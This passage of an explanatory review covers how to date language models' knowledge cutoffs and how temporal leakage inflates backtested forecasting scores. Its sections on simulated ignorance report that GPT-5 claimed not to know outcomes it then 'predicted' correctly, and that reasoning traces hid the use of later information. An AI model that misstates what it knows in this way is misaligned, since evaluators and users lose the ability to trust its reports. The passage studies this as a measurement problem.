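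The earnings results are clearer. When asked to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies, Sol was close enough to the actual figure for 87% of results disclosed before its decline and 31% of those disclosed after its boundary. After subtracting the change in Qwen2.5-72B's score, the fall was 47 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, had a net fall of 16 points. Qwen3.8-27B and Haiku 5.5 had no significant net change.

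The models also forecast the same earnings from financial reports and company guidance published before the quarter began. Their errors grew in the later period, but so did Qwen2.5-72B's, and none of the differences in the main error measure was significant. Sol could recall many of the earlier results when asked, but this memory did not clearly improve its forecasts.

### Several dates for the same model

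Different methods give widely different cutoffs for Llama 3.1, which Meta reports as December 2023. For the 70-billion-parameter version, *HindsightBench* gives the same month and *LLMLagBench* finds the last drop in September 2023. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the verb probe gives 2022 and the perplexity probe gives May 2019. These results are compatible if the training data runs to late 2023 but contains many more copies of old Wikipedia articles than of new ones.

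A model's reliable recall can also end before its training data does. OpenAI reports a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and *FinCutBench* measures its boundary as June. But Li and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's summary of the training content, the company collected some of the data as late as August 6. A question test can show that a model knows about a period, but a wrong answer or a refusal can't show that the training data contains nothing from that period.

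The table compares each method's dates with those given by developers. The gaps between them are only a rough guide to error, because developers define cutoffs differently and the methods date different things. The table's figure for *LLMLagBench* uses the last drop for the 23 models with both dates.

| Method | Access needed | What it dates | Typical gap from the developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|
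| Perplexity over article versions | Token probabilities and dated versions of a source | The version that dominates the model's knowledge of that source | 2.71 years on average, 13 models |
| Verb tense after a year | Token probabilities | The year at which verbs change from past to present or future | 0.85 years on average, 13 models |
| *LLMLagBench* | Answers only | Drops in knowledge of news | 3 months (median), 23 models |
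| *HindsightBench* | Answers only | The last month of recalled market movements | 4 months (median), 7 models; mostly early |
| *FinCutBench* | Answers only | The end of the decline in financial knowledge | 0 to 4 months late, 5 models |

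## What uncertain cutoffs mean for testing forecasts on past events

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, and developers may have replaced the model by then. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. They already know the outcomes, so they can score the forecasts immediately.

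In a backtest, a model forecasts events as if from a past date, called the as-of date. The test measures forecasting only if the model has no information from after that date. Researchers call the use of later information temporal leakage. To prevent it, they usually choose questions that resolved after the model's reported cutoff. *Dated Data* does not study forecasting, but it bears on this precaution, which depends on what a reported cutoff guarantees.

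### Errors in both directions

If a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its reported one, it forecasts from outdated facts. It might base an election forecast on a candidate who has since retired, and its score would understate how well it reasons from current information. If the effective cutoff is later, the model can reproduce outcomes from its training data instead of forecasting them, and its score will be too good.

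A model's training data can include text written after its effective cutoff, and that text may reveal the outcome of an event the model is asked to forecast. RedPajama's effective cutoff is mid-2019, but its training data runs to 2023. A tester who took mid-2019 as the end of its knowledge might ask it to forecast the 2020 American election. A backtest therefore needs the date of the newest text in the training data.

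*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka and three colleagues, gives a possible example of knowledge beyond a reported cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a reported cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it knew of no specific meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, although officials did not announce the meeting until November 8. The researchers could not confirm that this was leakage. October news reports had already discussed a November visit, so the model could have guessed the date.

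Two suggested safeguards are to use only events after the model's release, or to leave a buffer of a few months after the reported cutoff. A model can still have information about events after its release if the provider later adds facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A short buffer may not be enough, since *FinCutBench* measured GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge boundary at four months after the cutoff OpenAI reported.

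The choice of questions can also reveal answers, whatever the model's cutoff. Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is in 2025, and that the question already has an answer, can work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 test set had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting.

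### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Testers who want to use older events often tell the model to ignore everything after the as-of date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that this has some effect on questions directly about a later event, but works poorly when the event only influences the answer. For example, a model might give no information about the pandemic when asked about it, but still forecast a collapse in 2020 airline revenue.

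Better instructions help a model keep to a cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. This raised accuracy from 39% to 59% on multiple-choice questions where later events mattered indirectly. Asking the model instead to think step by step lowered accuracy to 33%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts.

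An instruction can also change how a model describes its knowledge without changing that knowledge. Qian, Wang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For each fact, the model had to choose a value and label it as already known or predicted.

With no date in the prompt, GPT-5 stated that it already knew 39% of the outcomes. When instructed to answer as of the end of the previous month, it stated this for only 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Guessing would have been right about 27% of the time. In one case, with the date set at December 31, 2020, GPT-5 stated that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct figure of $55.51.

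Removing the facts that a model labels as known doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 was right on 75% of the facts it had labeled as unknown from the period its knowledge covered, compared with 33% for facts after that period.

Qian and colleagues recommend choosing test periods by measured boundaries instead of reported cutoffs. For Llama 3.3, they put the boundary in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. Backtesting on those ten quarters would be risky because most FinDendro questions ask for exact figures, and a model that can't recall an exchange rate from July 2022 may still remember who won an election that year. Tests with other questions put the boundary in late 2023 for Llama 3.1, a model of the same size with the same reported cutoff.

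Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the instruction on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after every model's cutoff. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

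Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. The problem was hard to detect from the written reasoning. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning contained no reference to later information, yet their remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were not much harder in themselves.

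The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, to which they assign a cutoff of January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. They attribute the difference to leaked outcomes. But if DeepSeek's training data ran later, it was also trained on more text about that autumn in general, including facts a forecaster could have known beforehand. Both kinds of knowledge violate the instruction, so the main finding stands, but the comparison doesn't show how much the models relied on memorized outcomes. The January date is also doubtful, because Qian and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published no cutoff for this model.

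### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not enough

The same difficulty affects the standard check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made early use of training cutoffs for this purpose in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, on programming and mathematics problems. For forecasts, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores alone cannot separate leakage from legitimate recent knowledge. For example, the training data of a model with a December 2025 cutoff covers the background to a January 2026 vote better than the background to a June vote, so the model may forecast the January vote better even if the data contains neither result.

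Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did so much better on the earlier half that the standard check would have reported leakage, with differences as large as 0.061 in Brier score. Treating these results as false alarms assumes that the published cutoffs cover all the training data, and a 30-day margin is too short if some cutoffs are months too early. In support of the assumption, they report that all five differences shrank sharply when they scored the models over a common period.

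The proof is short. Let $m$ be a model's average Brier score on questions before its cutoff, and $m_0$ the score it would have had using only legitimate information. The inflation due to leakage is

$$B = m_0 - m$$

A backtest measures the model's Brier score $m$ but not $m_0$, the score it would get without knowing the outcomes, which could be anything from $m$ to 1. If $m$ is 0.10, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90, and adding more questions does not narrow that range. A tester could limit the inflation to 0.15 by assuming that forecasts made without that knowledge would do at least as well as always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, but the backtest scores cannot establish that assumption.

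A reliable cutoff date can help show whether a model is recalling the outcomes of past events instead of forecasting them. General knowledge should become outdated gradually, while recall of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in forecast accuracy there suggests leakage. The drop will be smaller than the true leakage if the training data contains little text about the last months before the cutoff, and tests of recall in finance suggest this is often the case.

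The other option is to use a clean comparison model, which cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.08 between the earlier and later questions, and the comparison model's by 0.05. Leakage accounts for the 0.03 difference, provided that both models' general knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. A weak comparison model can fail to meet this condition. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.055 when they tested a Qwen3.5 model against the old GPT-3.5-Turbo, but found no significant leakage against GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar profile.

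### How partial recall inflates a score

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast $h$ and the outcome $Y$, with a weight $w$ for how much of the leaked signal the model uses:

$$P = (1-w)h + wY$$

The error shrinks by the factor $1-w$, and the Brier score squares the error, so leakage improves the score by

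$$(h-Y)^2\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens:

| Share of leaked signal used | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Half the signal therefore brings three quarters of the possible improvement in Brier score. The improvement is smaller when the outcome was less surprising. An honest forecast of 0.9 would already have had a Brier score of 0.01, so even perfect recall could have improved it by only 0.01. The formula applies only when leaked information moves the forecast towards the truth, which a false news report, for example, would not do.

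To test the formula and their methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed. Both copies gained the same recent background, so the only difference was that one could learn the answers. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

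With no documents about a question, the copies scored almost the same. One document improved the contaminated copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions, where the model used less of the leaked signal.

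The researchers then looked for a jump at the artificial cutoff, as an outside tester would. The jump was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Part of the excess came from the planted outcomes being 83% "no", which taught the contaminated copy to lean towards "no" and made its forecasts after the cutoff worse. A jump can therefore reveal leakage, but subtracting it from a model's score would not reliably correct the score.

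### What the tests found in current models

Zhang and Stadie found one such jump in the forecasts of a current model, GPT-5.5. They compared its backtest with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the events happened. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its reported cutoff of December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. *HindsightBench* had dated the end of the model's recall of market movements to June 2025. A tester who relied on that date could have used questions from that autumn, even though the model had apparently seen some of their outcomes.

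The evidence is limited. The comparison had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other. When Zhang and Stadie used two models from other companies for comparison, GPT-5.5's jump was 0.034, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 had no significant jump at their own cutoffs either. A separate analysis of five models, with GPT-5 for comparison, also found no significant leakage.

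The backtests may still have been contaminated despite these null results. The smallest effects the comparisons could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11 in the first set and from 0.046 to 0.098 in the second. Planting sixteen documents per question had inflated scores by only about 0.04, too little for any of the comparisons to detect reliably.

### Leaks through search

Many forecasting systems also search for news, which exposes them to later information even if the model's own knowledge ends early enough. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and search engines rank old pages using what people have since found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

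Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage by splitting a model's written explanation into claims and finding when each claim first became public. They also estimated how much each claim influenced the forecast by rerunning the forecast with different subsets of the claims. If a claim that became public after the as-of date accounts for 60% of the total influence, the leakage rate is 60%.

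On questions that had resolved after every tested model's cutoff, the rate was below 1% without search. With a date-filtered search, it rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. Checking the claims and discarding those from after the as-of date lowered it to between 2.7% and 4.2%. The method counts only what a model writes down, so it would miss the kind of recall that *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found even when the written reasoning showed no sign of it.

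A fixed archive is a more direct solution. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) lets models search an archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, but returns only those written before the as-of date. Search still improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. The archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so the test also needs models trained before the events. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) adds that the software that converts text into numbers for searching is often a language model too, and needs its own cutoff.

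### Unresolved questions and dated models

Asking about events that have not happened yet avoids all of these problems. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) collected six models' forecasts before each kickoff in a football tournament with 104 matches. But a single tournament covers a narrow range of subjects. Forecasts of future events also can't be scored until the events happen, and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that scores from different periods are not comparable because the questions differ.

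As a compromise, that paper offers 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models it tests. Such a set becomes unsafe as newer models appear. For example, OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as August 6, so that data could include the outcomes of questions that resolved in July.

Another approach is to train point-in-time models, which learn only from text dated before a fixed day. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The team selected web pages by the date they were collected, which keeps out later news, though many of the pages are much older. They also used a perplexity test to check that each model's knowledge ended at its cutoff year.

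The series gives a rough measure of how much leakage can add. The researchers had the models judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. When each year's headlines were rated by a model trained only on earlier data, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 percentage points.

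Point-in-time models are still small. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, and Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) reached 4 billion in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size, though they argue that avoiding leakage now reduces performance very little. On FinDendro's financial facts, the smaller point-in-time models that Qian and colleagues tested did little better than chance even for years before their cutoffs.

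The dates on documents can also be wrong. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text that was supposed to end in 1930. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Possible causes include modern documents with faulty dates and old books with newer introductions or footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a similar project, cites Cheng and colleagues on the difficulty of building a training set with a well-defined cutoff.

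Zhang and Stadie point out that even a model whose cutoff is known exactly could be too outdated to stand in for the current model that a tester wants to assess, because the older model's cutoff would have to come before every question in the test.
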